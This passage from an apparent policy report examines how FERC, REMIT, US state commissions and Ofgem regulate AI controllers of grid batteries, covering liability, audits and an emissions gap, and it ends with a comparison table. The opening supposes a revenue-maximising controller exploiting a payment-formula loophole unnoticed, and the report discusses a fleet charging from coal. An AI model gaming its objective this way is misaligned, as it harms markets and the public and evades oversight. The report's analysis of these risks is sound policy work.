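FERC's rule is harder than REMIT to apply to a learned controller, because FERC has to show that the company acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. In the JPMorgan case described earlier, people designed the subsidiary's bids, and investigators could ask what those people were trying to achieve. If a program trained to maximise revenue found a similar loophole in a payment formula and nobody at the company noticed, FERC might struggle to prove intent. If an employee had seen the strange bids and let them continue because they were profitable, recklessness would be much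 easier to prove.

This gives companies a reason not to look too closely at what their software does, although a company that deliberately avoids looking may be reckless too. Mondaq recommends audit trails and human oversight as a defence against enforcement, and warns that generators using similar AI models could be accused of collusion even if their programs coordinated by accident. Australia's regulator avoids part of this problem by holding companies to the same duties for automated bids as for any others.

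Some American markets also impose a financial penalty on a power station or battery that promised to be available in a shortage but does not perform. The penalty protects reliability, and a battery avoids it by supplying power during the shortage, regardless of which plant charged it.

If a controller causes an accident, the victims may sue in the ordinary courts. Mondaq lists three possible claims: one against the supplier for a defective product, one against the generator for negligent oversight or testing, and one for an abnormally dangerous activity. Negligence is difficult to apply here because, as Reed and colleagues explain, responsibility for a machine's failure usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and what precautions were taken, and many AI errors may be hard to foresee. Insurance may not cover the losses either, because standard commercial policies can exclude those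 related to AI. A lawsuit over emissions is even less likely to succeed, since no individual could show that the fleet's 395 tonnes had caused their particular loss.

### Inquiries by American states

State commissions regulate utilities' prices and investments, so they are better placed than NERC to ask who pays for an algorithm's decisions. But as of August 2026, according to Mondaq, no state commission had issued formal guidance on using AI in utility operations.

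Arizona's commission had opened an inquiry, under docket AU-00000A-26-0060. It asked electric, gas and water utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, and expected to hold a workshop in October 2026. Those subjects are sensible for a commission that approves utilities' spending, but the questions as described do not focus on software that acts by itself. They also would not necessarily reach a private company that uses batteries to trade in the wholesale market.

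New York has chosen to audit its utilities' use of AI. An audit can reveal more than a questionnaire if the auditors examine the software and its records instead of relying on the utilities' own accounts. Neither an audit nor an inquiry sets a standard for controllers, but either could give a commission the evidence to write one. The commissions should ask for the kind of disclosure described earlier, because a list of products and purposes would not reveal a controller's objective.

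Federal policy on AI in infrastructure has concentrated on security. In January 2025, the Trump administration revoked an earlier executive order on AI risks. A June 2026 order directed agencies to protect infrastructure against AI-enabled threats and to set up a cybersecurity clearinghouse for infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse may help a utility keep attackers out of its battery software, but it does not address harmful objectives that the owner chose.

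California's battery programme remains the clearest exception, because it includes an emissions test. However, the test is a condition of a subsidy, so it covers only owners who apply for that subsidy.

### Ofgem's guidance in Great Britain

Great Britain has chosen guidance instead of new rules. Ofgem, the energy regulator, published *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* in May 2025 for anyone involved with AI in the sector, including network companies, software developers and consumer groups. It sets out good practice on safety, security, fairness and environmental sustainability.

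Ofgem says that AI systems cannot be fully tested or completely explained, and gives neural networks and reinforcement learning as examples. This is too sweeping, since an engineer can exhaustively test a very small network, but it is a fair warning about most useful ones. Ofgem advises companies to manage these limits by deciding who is responsible for each system, telling senior managers how it is performing, inviting independent challenge and planning for faults. The guidance covers a system's whole life, so it includes advice on both design and behaviour.

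The guidance adds no enforceable duties. Companies with energy licences must already obey their licence conditions, which include treating consumers fairly, and Ofgem considers the existing framework appropriate for AI. A supplier whose algorithm treated vulnerable customers unfairly could therefore be in breach of its licence. Ofgem has less power over a software company without a licence, even one that controls thousands of batteries. The Energy Act 2023 gave ministers the power to require licences for companies that remotely control household devices, which could close part of this gap.

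On sustainability, Ofgem mainly discusses the electricity that data centres use. That is a real concern, but a grid controller's decisions probably affect emissions more than its computers do. Suppose the computers draw a constant 10 kilowatts, a high estimate for a program that makes a decision every five minutes. On a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, they would cause about 0.1 tonnes a day. The coal-charging fleet adds nearly 4,000 times as much through its choice of charging hours. A company could report the computers' consumption and follow the advice on governance without ever examining the emissions caused by its controller's decisions.

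Ofgem has not ruled out going further, and the four headings would be a reasonable place to start. For example, it could ask companies to report how their controllers change marginal emissions, without demanding their code. Britain still has the version of REMIT it inherited from the EU. It bans manipulation but predates the EU's rules on algorithmic trading, so British battery traders do not have to comply with Article 5a at home.

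### The gap on emissions

The EU, Britain and some American states make large fossil-fuel power stations pay for their CO2. As in the earlier example, a high enough carbon price can stop the coal-charging trade. Where the price is too low, or where there is none, as in Texas, the rules for AI and electricity markets do not make up for that.

Rules on fairness or equipment may help with some harms that a carbon price misses, but only if someone traces the harm to the controller. The table omits carbon prices and compares the regimes by what they require of the controller or its owner.

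| Regime | Must the objective be disclosed? | Is the controller tested before use? | Are results measured? | Are emissions covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | To authorities, in the technical documentation | Yes, by the provider | Yes, by the provider, to check compliance with the Act | Only through reports of serious environmental harm |
| REMIT, algorithmic trading | Trading strategy and limits, if the regulator asks | Yes, by the trading company | Yes, trades are monitored for manipulation | No |
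| NERC reliability standards | No | Mainly for cybersecurity | Yes, including imbalances and critical network limits | No |
| FERC manipulation rule | No general duty | No | Yes, FERC monitors market behaviour | No |
| Arizona and New York inquiries | No general duty; utilities answer questions about their use of AI | No new requirement | No new requirement | No new requirement |
| Ofgem guidance | No | Left to each company's risk management | Recommended, through performance indicators | Good practice only, mainly for AI's own electricity use |
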